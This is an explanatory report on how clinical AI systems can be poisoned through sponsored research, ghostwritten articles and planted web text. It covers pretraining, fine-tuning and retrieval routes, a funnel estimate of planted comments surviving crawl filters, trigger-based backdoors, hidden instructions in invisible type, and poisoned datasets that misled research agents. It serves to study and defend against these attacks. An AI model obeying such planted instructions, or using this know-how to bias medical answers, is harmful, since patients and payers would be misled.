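# Data poisoning of clinical AI through published literature and promotional content

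## How medical AI systems take in text, and who has money at stake in it

Clinical AI systems answer medical questions for clinicians or patients. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes its answers a word or so at a time. If a doctor or patient asks such a system which drug to start for high blood pressure, the answer depends on what other people have written about blood pressure. Some of that writing comes from interested parties, the companies or people who make money if the system favours a particular product.

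Interested parties shaped medical text long before language models existed. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, note that private sponsors see research as an investment and that medical research over-reports positive results. A doctor who reads a sponsored article can look for the funding statement, but someone who reads an AI system's answer based on that article may see neither the article nor the statement.

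Suppose four drugs, A, B, C and D, suit a patient with high blood pressure equally well, and the company that makes drug A wants AI systems to name drug A first. The company's text can enter an answer through pretraining, fine-tuning or retrieval. These routes differ considerably in who can add text to them, how long the effect lasts and how hard it is to undo.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve those predictions. Each document usually changes many parameters slightly, so nobody can find an article in the finished model and delete it.

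Outsiders can get text into training data because models need so much of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers therefore scrape a wide range of sources, and no one can check them all.

Almost anyone who can post on a public web page can try to get text into training data, though most attempts fail. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up there. About 3.4% of roughly 182,000 archived pages had comments. Software that extracts a page's main text kept the comment in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use against spam, non-English text and poor writing. Multiplied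 together, these figures give about 0.13% of pages. That is a small share, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. The estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, so it would be lower if it accounted for moderators who delete spam.

Automated web advertisements did not get into the training data, because their wording does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save. A model might therefore learn about drug A from an article or a comment, but not from a banner. Ordinary-looking prose also holds up best under later processing. Some developers use software to rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, rewriting removed nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to bias a model's output on a subject.

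For medical questions, journals probably matter more than comment sections. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, counts the medical terms in The Pile, another large training set, in its supplement. Most of them come from PubMed abstracts and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Blood-pressure terms are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. This helps the maker of drug A. The company could hardly change what a model learns about blood pressure in general, but comparatively few documents mention drug A by name, and the company may have paid for a large share of them.

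What a model learns in pretraining stays with it as long as it is in use and carries over to products that other developers build on it, though further training can weaken it. After further training on clean examples, the smallest of Graf and colleagues' models kept about 40% of a planted preference, and one eleven times larger kept under 15%. All their models were tiny by commercial standards, so it is unclear how far the trend continues at larger sizes.

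Removing the influence of particular records from a trained model is expensive. NIST divides the methods into exact ones, which retrain the model from scratch or from a saved earlier state, and approximate ones, which adjust the parameters to cancel that influence. Both require the developer to know which records to remove, and there may be no list of the lawful sponsored articles in the training data.

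### Fine-tuning

Few hospitals or medical software firms pretrain their own models. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, observe that pretraining takes too much computing power and data for most developers, many of whom fine-tune an existing model or add retrieval to it. These developers inherit whatever the original developer's web crawl contained.

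Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with answers that doctors have written. Many developers also ask people to compare answers, then train the model to favour the kind they preferred. Both methods change the model's parameters, as pretraining does.

Far fewer people can contribute data at this stage, only those who write the examples, rate the answers, or supply the articles and patient records. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 breast cancer case study, lists BioBERT among the models trained on biomedical articles and GatorTron among those trained on de-identified patient records. The maker of drug A has no access to a hospital's records and normally cannot rate answers for a developer, but it can still influence the model if the developer chooses review articles or teaching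 material that the company paid for.

When a model is trained on fewer examples, each one has more influence. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's output whenever a question contained a particular trigger phrase.

The effect lasts as long as that version of the model stays in use, and the evidence on whether later training removes it is mixed. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which deliberately built hidden behaviours survived standard safety training. In Graf and colleagues' study, later training mostly removed the planted preference from the larger models. A slight bias toward drug A is more like that preference than a behaviour set off by a hidden trigger, which is somewhat reassuring.

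A developer can undo bad fine-tuning by going back to the original model and fine-tuning it again on a cleaned dataset. This costs far less than repeating pretraining, provided someone recorded what went into the dataset. Goh and colleagues want developers to document sources, curation and filters for this reason. Such a record is part of a text's provenance, meaning who produced it, who paid for it and how it has changed.

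### Retrieval

In retrieval, the system looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from, without changing the model's parameters. A system that searches the open web may pick up any page that ranks well, so anyone with a website can supply text to it. If a hospital assistant searches only local protocols and an approved set of guidelines, only the people who maintain that collection can add text to it. Tools that search medical journals fall between these extremes, since journals legitimately publish sponsored papers on drug A alongside other papers.

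An attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered existing datasets, wrote misleading descriptions for them and let AI research agents find them on hosting sites. The altered data steered the agents' conclusions, undetected, in about half of 450 runs. The five topics included traffic stops and hiring but no medical question, so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how it would affect a clinical system.

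A document in a retrieval system can affect answers as soon as a question brings it up, and it stops affecting them when it leaves the index or ranks too low to be retrieved. Once someone notices a bad document, the operator can delete it or block its site in minutes. This doesn't correct patient notes and prescriptions that were based on earlier answers.

One text can take all three paths. A sponsored review of drug A might appear in search results this month, in a developer's fine-tuning set next year, and in a web crawl later used to pretrain a new model. Deleting it from the search index would not remove it from the fine-tuning set or the crawl.

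### What counts as data poisoning

Data poisoning means placing text where an AI system will learn from it or retrieve it, in order to change the system's answers. Security researchers often define the term more narrowly. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count only attacks on training and fine-tuning, and separate data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure. NIST also ties data poisoning to control over training data. It classifies tampering with a retrieval library as "indirect prompt injection" because the attacker controls something the system consults while running. The broader sense suits medicine better, because a drug maker that plants such text profits equally whether it works through training or retrieval, and may never learn which it was.

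Poisoning is defined by its purpose, which separates it from ordinary bias. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) draws the same distinction, between training data that is "naturally bad" and data that someone has poisoned deliberately. Suppose drug A's maker ran more trials than its three rivals and published the favourable ones more readily. A model trained on that literature might well name drug A first, even though nobody had tried to influence a model. The developer would address this by changing how the evidence is weighed, not by looking for an attacker.

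Advertising is a message to people that a sponsor pays for, and the rules require it to name that sponsor. A truthful product page for drug A does not become an attack because a crawler copies it. Generative engine optimisation, the shaping of web content so that AI systems cite it or repeat its message, is harder to classify. Read literally, the definition of poisoning covers it, since its purpose is to change the answers. But calling a true, labelled and lawful page an attack would blur the difference between that page and a fabricated trial. It makes more sense to treat such work as promotion while the claims are true and the sponsor is visible, and as poisoning once either condition fails.

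A document can also contain hidden instructions, perhaps in invisible type, for the model to recommend drug A and disregard other sources. This can work because, as NIST explains, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A filter that strips out commands would not stop a fabricated trial, which contains no commands and works by passing as evidence.

Two further points from Fendley and colleagues apply to commercial text. In "clean label" poisoning, a human checker would judge every altered example to be correctly labelled. Promotional writing can have the same property when each sentence is true but the selection is skewed. They also observe that poisoning by deletion remains understudied, since almost all the research concerns text that attackers insert or substitute. Deletion is a familiar problem in medicine, where some trials go unpublished and some reviews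 leave out side effects.

### Who might do it

A threat model describes who might interfere with a system, what they can do and what they want. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) built one for health care from eight scenarios, which they describe as projections, not documented incidents. Most of the attackers are insiders, such as a staff member who biases a clinical model's medication advice by submitting feedback on its answers. The attackers' motives include competitive advantage and financial gain.

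An interested party more often works publicly and from outside, using text it is entitled to publish. The lawfulness entries in the table below give the usual position, which varies by country.

| Interested party | What they can write | What they want | Is it lawful? | How it could be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or device maker | Trial reports, reviews, product pages, teaching material for doctors | Its product named first; a risk left out | Mostly, if claims are true, cover an approved use and name the sponsor. Hidden authorship (ghostwriting) breaks journal rules and sometimes the law | Funding statements; registered trials with no published result; answers that change when one source is removed |
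| Marketing agency | Articles, comparison pages and comments for a client | Usually the client's product named first or cited | Yes for accurate, labelled content; often no for fake reviews or undisclosed payment | The same wording on unrelated sites within a short time |
| Supplement seller | Shop pages, blogs, testimonials, forum posts | Its product suggested beside or instead of a drug; interactions with medicines left out | Often for general wellness claims; usually not for claims to treat a disease | Claims that lead back to the seller's own pages and to no trial |
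| Paper mill (a business that sells ready-made papers to people who need publications) | Fabricated or recycled journal articles | Fees; it may favour a drug by accident or to order | Breaks journal rules and can amount to fraud | Reused images, impossible numbers, retractions |
| Competitor | Comparative studies, articles and comments about a rival's drug | The rival disparaged, its risks put first | Usually for true comparisons; no for knowingly false ones | Criticism that traces to one owner and has no match in regulators' documents |
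| Short seller (a trader who profits when a share price falls) | Investment reports, social media posts | Alarm about a company's product | Usually for honest criticism; no for false statements meant to move the price | A burst of alarming text around large trades |

Paper mills differ from the others because their customers want a line on a CV, and most of them presumably do not care how a chatbot answers questions about blood pressure. The papers are false but not aimed at any AI system, so they fall outside the definition of data poisoning unless someone orders one for that purpose. They can still do the same damage to a chatbot's answers.

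### How a correct answer can be a bought one

Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions a month for which all four blood-pressure drugs are suitable. It names drug A first in 2,500 answers before the company's campaign and in 4,000 afterwards. A doctor who checks any one of the 4,000 will find nothing wrong with it, since drug A is a proper choice for that patient. The campaign has still gained the company 1,500 extra first mentions a month, which can be seen only by comparing the order of the names across thousands of answers.

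Tests of medical accuracy will miss this because a multiple-choice exam rewards a correct option, and here every option is correct. Goh and colleagues point out that even models trained on data poisoned with outright misinformation score about as well as others on standard medical benchmarks. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that biased medication recommendations could go unnoticed for six to twelve months because they would look like normal variation in clinical practice. That figure is a judgement, not based on an observed case, but the reasoning applies directly to drug A.

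A better test measures preference. Graf and colleagues checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring one company than to the same sentence with a rival's name in its place, using pairs such as Pfizer and Moderna. Their planted text gave reasons found in ordinary brochures, such as safety, cost or innovation. For the blood-pressure drugs, the equivalent test is to count how often each drug is named first across many questions.

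The count needs a baseline, because equally suitable drugs won't necessarily each come first a quarter of the time. An older or cheaper drug may be mentioned more often for legitimate reasons. A paired test provides that baseline. The tester asks a system the same question with and without one source and compares the answers. This is easy with retrieval, where the tester can remove the document. For pretraining, the tester would need two models that differ only in whether their training data included that text. Graf and colleagues built roughly this at small scale, but no hospital can do so for a commercial system.

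The patient who receives drug A may be no worse off. But if drug A costs more than the other three, whoever pays for the prescriptions will spend more. If a safety problem with it emerges later, more people will be taking it than otherwise would have been.

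## How financial interests shape the medical literature

Clinical AI systems learn much of their medicine from journal articles, and the company that sells a treatment has often paid for the trial behind the article. Researchers have been comparing sponsored trials with others for about 25 years. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 of these comparisons, which together cover more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored drug and device studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favourable efficacy results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

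Lundh's team found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how investigators assigned patients to treatments, whether they concealed the assignment, or how many patients they lost track of. Sponsored trials did somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who receives which treatment. The bias therefore probably comes from what a company compares its drug with, which results reach a journal, and how the article describes them, none of which these checks cover.

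### Selective publication

Selective publication means publishing favourable trial results more often than unfavourable ones. Robert Rosenthal named it the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which the journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance.

Measuring the problem requires a list of all the trials, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs, because a company seeking approval must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched for published articles matching the 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, in the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants.

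The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 trials it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive outcome, and only three were presented as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of all 74 (51%) by the FDA's judgment. The drugs also appeared 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

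The exaggeration varied between drugs, from 11% to 69%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the same data, reports that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from zero for fluoxetine to 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion. This variation matters to anyone who wants one drug named first, because exaggerating every antidepressant by a third would leave their order unchanged. Mirtazapine's effect was exaggerated by 0.22 on the scale that researchers use to compare effects, and that of one form of paroxetine by 0.03. The difference is more than half the average effect of the whole group, which was 0.31 in the FDA's data.

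The published articles gave little sign that anything was missing. Reviewers often look for missing trials by checking whether small studies show suspiciously large effects, since small unfavourable studies are the easiest to leave unpublished. The later analysis found no such pattern on inspection for any of the 12 drugs. Turner's team could not tell whether companies and authors had held articles back or journal editors and peer reviewers had rejected them.

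### How missing trials inflate an effect

Selective publication can inflate a drug's apparent effect even if nobody alters any data. Suppose a drug's true effect is that the average patient taking it does 0.20 standard deviations better than the average patient on placebo. Many trials test the drug, each with 50 patients per arm. Chance makes their estimates vary around 0.20, with a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.20.

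By the usual convention, an estimate is significant and favourable if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, which here means at least 0.392. This threshold is 0.96 standard errors above the true effect, so a normally distributed estimate reaches it about 17% of the time. If journals publish only significant favourable trials, about 17 in 100 trials are published.

The average of those 17 follows from the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with everything below some cut-off removed:

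average published effect = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ

Here μ is the true effect, σ is the standard error, c is the cut-off, φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under that curve to the left of a. When a = 0.96, φ(a) is 0.252 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.169, so their ratio is 1.49. The average published effect is 0.20 + 0.20 × 1.49, or about 0.50, which is two and a half times the true effect even though every trial was conducted honestly.

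The same formula gives the results for other drugs and trial sizes:

| True effect | Patients per arm | Share of trials that appear | Average published effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 71% | 0.60 |

The estimate for a useless drug is 0.47, almost the same as for a drug with a small real benefit. Readers can tell the two apart by the number of articles, but only if they know how many trials took place. Larger trials help a great deal, because an estimate of 0.20 can then be statistically significant without a lucky sample.

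Real journals do print some unfavourable trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up with the same main title, compared the older antidepressants with four newer ones that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. For the older drugs, 4 of 37 negative trials (11%) appeared in a form that agreed with the FDA (the follow-up's count differs by one from the original's), compared with 7 of 15 (47%) for the newer drugs. All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs appeared. If the non-significant trials with 50 patients per arm appeared at these rates alongside the significant ones, the average published effect would fall from 0.50 to 0.37 at the older drugs' rate and to 0.25 at the newer drugs' rate.

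The newer drugs' effect size was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, though approval favours the doses that did best. The median trial of a newer drug had about 440 patients, three times as many as for the older drugs. Judging by the table above, part of the drop in inflation may be due to larger trials rather than more candid publication. Turner's team could not formally test whether the inflation had changed, and four drugs of one class are a small sample.

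### Outcome switching

A trial's primary outcome is the measure that the investigators choose in advance to judge the treatment. A trial of a useless drug that records ten unrelated outcomes has about a 22% chance that at least one will significantly favour the drug. If the investigators can choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, they can publish that chance finding as a success. Such changes are called outcome switching, which includes dropping the planned outcome, adding a new one, swapping a primary outcome for a secondary one, or changing when an outcome is measured.

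Researchers measure outcome switching by comparing a trial's published article with its entry in a public register. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2015), a review of 27 such studies, found a discrepancy in a median of 31% of trials, and half the studies fell between 17% and 45%. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* (2019) examined 389 trials and found that 130 (33.4%) had changed at least one primary outcome. The most common change, in 66 trials, was that the article left out the registered primary outcome or did not label it as primary.

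It's harder to show that the changes favour the product, because a discrepancy can have a good reason, such as a measure that turned out to be impractical. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found switched outcomes in 23 of 101 trials. The direction of the change could be judged in 16 of these, and it favoured a significant result in six. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes evidence of bias from a 2024 study of stroke trials, which linked omitted outcomes to negative findings and added outcomes to positive ones. Switching is also not limited to companies, since Lundh's team found no difference in selective outcome reporting between sponsored and other trials.

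Investigators can also change the analysis. The FDA judged that two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had each failed on the primary outcome. The company published them only as one combined article, which used a different method for handling patients who dropped out and reported a significant benefit. Turner's team combined the FDA's original results for the same two trials and got an effect of 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, compatible with no effect. The article did report the two separate failures, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

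### Choice of comparator

A company can also make its drug look good by testing it against something weak. The maker of blood-pressure drug A might compare it with a placebo, or with a low dose of drug B. Either trial could be honest and well run, but neither would show whether drug A works better than drug B at its normal dose. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes two trials of new drugs for advanced prostate cancer that gave the control group placebo, although doctors already had several modestly effective treatments. The survival benefit was therefore probably smaller than the trials suggested.

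The best counts of suboptimal control arms come from cancer research. Reviewers judged 13.2% of 453 trials of new cancer drugs in China between 2016 and 2021 to have a suboptimal control arm, according to *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*. About half of those control arms used treatments that clinical guidelines did not recommend. The same paper cites estimates of 17% to 25% for the trials behind FDA cancer approvals from 2013 to 2019. The Chinese trials with suboptimal controls produced positive results more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

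These counts do not show that sponsorship was the reason. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* offers a more direct comparison, covering 157 trials of biologic drugs (medicines made from living cells) published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. Industry-funded trials were more likely than others to use a placebo or no comparator, and more likely to report significant benefits. A placebo is a legitimate choice when no good treatment exists, and the FDA's antidepressant trials all used one. But a reader choosing among several drugs learns little from placebo trials.

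Even direct comparisons between rival drugs can mislead. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* is an analysis of company-funded trials of schizophrenia drugs. The three results in its title cannot all be right, so at least one must partly reflect how the trials were designed or reported.

### Spin

Spin is wording that makes a trial's result look better than its data show. Often, a trial fails on its primary outcome, but its abstract opens with a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients that did well. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Most of the 25 used optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant finding "encouraging".

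Spin is more common in reports of trials whose primary outcome was not significant. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (2017), which pools earlier measurements, gives a median of 16.3% of abstracts for trials designed to show that one treatment is better. For such trials with a non-significant primary outcome, the median is 60.5%, from five measurements that range from 40% to 68%. Two other samples of non-significant trials gave similar results. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) found spin in 53 of 93 heart-disease abstracts and 62 of the 93 main texts. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found it in 35 of 66 abstracts from allergy and immunology journals. All these figures depend on people judging wording, so differences between them may partly reflect how strict the raters were.

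For AI systems, spin probably matters most in the abstract. Abstracts are free on PubMed, while many full articles require a subscription, so a model may well have had access to the abstract but not to the table that contradicts it. Separate experiments test how models respond to spin.

Researchers also spin their results when they have no commercial sponsor, presumably out of ambition and the wish to publish. Acupuncture has no drug company behind it, yet *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found spin in the abstract's conclusion for 44 of 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant results (56%). Sponsorship seems to increase spin further, since the Cochrane review found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers).

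### Ghostwriting and publication planning

Ghostwriting means writing a paper for named authors while hiding who wrote or paid for it. Because the writer's name is missing, the best evidence tends to come from lawsuits. More than 14,000 women brought claims against the drug company Wyeth over breast cancer they developed while taking its menopause treatment Prempro. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses them to reconstruct how Wyeth worked with DesignWrite, a company that produces medical articles for drug makers. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, but the documents are public, so others can check her quotations.

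Prempro combines an oestrogen with a progestin, a second hormone that protects against womb cancer caused by the oestrogen. Through the 1990s, promoters claimed that such hormones prevented heart disease, dementia and other illnesses of old age. In 1998, a randomised trial of women with heart disease found no benefit for the heart. The Women's Health Initiative enrolled more than 26,000 women, according to *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues, 2011). It stopped its trial of the combined treatment in 2002 because of harm. The trial showed that the treatment raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease.

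In 1997 DesignWrite proposed a publication plan to Wyeth that listed messages about hormones and the kinds of article that would carry them, including reviews, case reports, editorials and letters. It pointed out that doctors rely heavily on journal articles for credible information about products. Wyeth hired it that year to write 20 review articles at $20,000 each. Wyeth's marketing department then held monthly meetings to discuss outlines and strategy, and in 2002 Wyeth's managers asked for at least one study a month as part of a push for more positive articles.

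At a planning meeting in 2000, participants suggested John Eden as the author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's instructions were, in part, to explain why progestins might not be responsible. DesignWrite normally wrote a first draft, revised it to suit Wyeth, and only then sent it to the named author, whose comments, if any, went into a third draft. DesignWrite also helped to submit papers and answer reviewers. Eden's article came out in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* in May 2003, the year after the Women's Health Initiative result. It stated that studies of biological mechanisms had given no basis for blaming progestin.

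Some named authors did real work on the articles. One, Leiblum, objected that the outline she received had many factual errors and overstated the role of hormones, and she agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite accepted her changes. Another tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth paid people to put their names on articles. In general, though, DesignWrite and Wyeth let authors revise the text as long as they kept the marketing message.

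Wyeth also planned to say that raloxifene, a competing osteoporosis drug, might worsen hot flashes and that its long-term effects were unknown. Because Wyeth was developing its own drug of the same type, it later had DesignWrite suggest that future drugs of that type might be better. A 2001 ghostwritten article anticipated the next generation of these drugs.

Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on one expert meeting, the resulting journal supplement, and the accreditation that let doctors earn training credit. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians. It disclosed a grant from Wyeth and carried a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own, but did not mention DesignWrite, which received $25,000 per article. Journal articles could also promote uses that Wyeth could not lawfully advertise because the FDA had not approved them, such as preventing dementia.

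Nobody knows how common ghostwriting is. Fugh-Berman listed only articles that the documents show in detail were ghostwritten, and she cites evidence of ghostwriting for several other drugs, including Vioxx and Paxil. *Biomedical Research and Corporate Interests* cites a 2001 survey that counted 182 medical communication companies in the United States, though many of them may only edit prose and prepare conference slides.

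The plan was to influence doctors, so none of this was data poisoning. But a developer who trained a model only on peer-reviewed journals would have kept Eden's article, which had a named academic author and appeared in a respected journal.

### Several papers from one trial, and paper mills

One trial can legitimately produce several articles, for example on different outcomes or on longer follow-up. In addition to its reviews, DesignWrite wrote four manuscripts about the trials of low-dose Prempro, at $25,000 each. Readers may count the same patients more than once when a trial appears in several articles. Suppose four trials of equal size find effects of 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, for an average of 0.20. If the first trial appears in three articles and a reviewer takes them for separate trials, the average rises to 0.30. *The Impact of Industry Funding* names this repetition as one reason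 why sponsored drugs look better in pooled analyses, but does not report how often it occurs. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a language model recognises the repeats.

Paper mills sell ready-made articles, and the patients described in them may never have existed. Corrections for selective publication assume that the trials are honest and some are missing, so they cannot adjust for invented ones. Counts of paper-mill articles are likely to be too low, since the articles are meant to pass as ordinary research. Fabrication has also become cheaper. Gyevnár and colleagues note that a company once needed large budgets, professional writers and cooperative academics to place misleading research, while generative AI now lets someone without those resources produce fabricated content in bulk.

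### What trial registration has changed

Trial registration requires investigators to describe a trial publicly before it begins, so that others can notice if it goes unreported or changes. The United States opened its register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors announced that their journals would require advance registration for publication, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of their results.

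Data on the newer antidepressants suggest that trial registration helped. Turner's team lists 30 trials, 22 of them with a registry number. All six trials that never reached a journal are among the eight without one. Two of the registered trials, both of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined article. The pattern doesn't prove that registration led to the others being published, because five of the six missing trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, and the trials without a number probably took place earlier, when habits were different. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway. They found no reporting bias for the two drugs approved in 2013.

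Trial registration works only if investigators register on time and somebody checks. In the 2019 sample of switched outcomes, reviewers excluded 170 of the initial 559 articles (30%) because the trial was unregistered, was registered only after it had finished, or had no clear primary outcome on the register. Journals that require advance registration do not always enforce it. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* examined five psychiatry journals with such a rule between 2009 and 2013. Of 181 trials that should have been registered in advance, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered late, about half of them by a year or more.

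Outcome switching has also continued, even where trial registers make it easy to see. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials had switched a primary outcome, and 16 of those articles justified the change. These trials may be unusual, since investigators designed them in a hurry for a disease they knew little about. In the colorectal cancer sample, none of the 23 articles with switched outcomes mentioned the change. The problem appears milder in stomach, bowel and liver medicine, where *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (26.7%), most often a change in when investigators measured the outcome.

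Registration has had less effect on wording. Among the acupuncture trials, 48% of those registered in advance had spin in the abstract, compared with 65% of unregistered ones. Each group had only about 26 trials, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Registration also does not prevent a company from choosing a weak comparator, and it does not show who wrote the article.

The government has enforced the law weakly. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant paper, it had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results uncollected. Turner's team would prefer that journals adopt Registered Reports, a model in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the trial starts, so the result cannot influence acceptance. More than 300 journals offer this, but few major medical journals do.

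None of these reforms applies retroactively. Doctors still prescribe many of the older antidepressants, and the articles that exaggerated their effectiveness are still in the archives where developers get training text.

### The industry's case

Companies pay for most trials of new drugs, and no other funder could replace them. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017) reports that industry funds six times as many clinical trials in the United States as the federal government does. A developer who excluded all industry-sponsored research from a medical model's data would have little evidence on recent medicines, and the model would give worse advice.

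The Cochrane comparison found that sponsored trials are generally conducted no worse than others. Some also report results that are unflattering to their sponsors. Researchers could count the unpublished trials only because companies had reported them to the FDA. The Cochrane reviewers rated their evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and their evidence on favourable conclusions as low. The evidence on reported harms, from four papers, did not settle whether sponsored studies differ from others.

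Another defence is that companies back promising drugs and drop weak ones early, so their late-stage trials should succeed more often. This could partly explain the results in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Of 303 heavily cited trials funded only by industry, 279 (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, as did 85 of 106 (80%) funded jointly by industry and others. Positive trials probably also attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

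*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial. In Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*, economist Tamar Oostrom estimates that this effect accounts for about half the gap in efficacy between a sponsored drug and the others in its trial. Companies choosing to fund better drugs cannot explain the effect, because the drugs compared were identical. Observable features of the trials did not explain it either, but selective publication accounted for an important part, and Oostrom suggests that preregistering trials may remove the bias. Her evidence covers only psychiatric drugs, which are assessed with patient rating scales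 that leave more room for interpretation than a count of deaths.

Outsiders still have limited means to check industry-sponsored trials. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 such trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor in only one trial. Some practices have since become more open. Among the most cited trials of 2019 to 2022, 409 had industry funding. Of these, 359 had a full protocol available, but only 5 had made their data available.

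## What planted or skewed text does during training

A comment praising drug A, or a sponsored review of it, can affect what a model learns only if a developer's software collects and keeps the text. The text then competes with everything else in the training data on the same subject. Researchers have measured both steps, mostly in separate experiments and on models far smaller than the ones doctors and patients use.

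### From a web page to the training data

Graf and colleagues call their estimate of the first step HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(in the training data) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(page passes the filters)

The table follows 100,000 web pages through these stages and splits the filters into three steps. The first applies simple rules about things like length, repetition and blocked addresses.

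| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Simple rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Writing-quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

These filters evaluate whole pages and don't check whether statements are true. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted text, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise the planted text over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve its chances of passing. Whether a planted claim passed seems to have depended mostly on the page around it.

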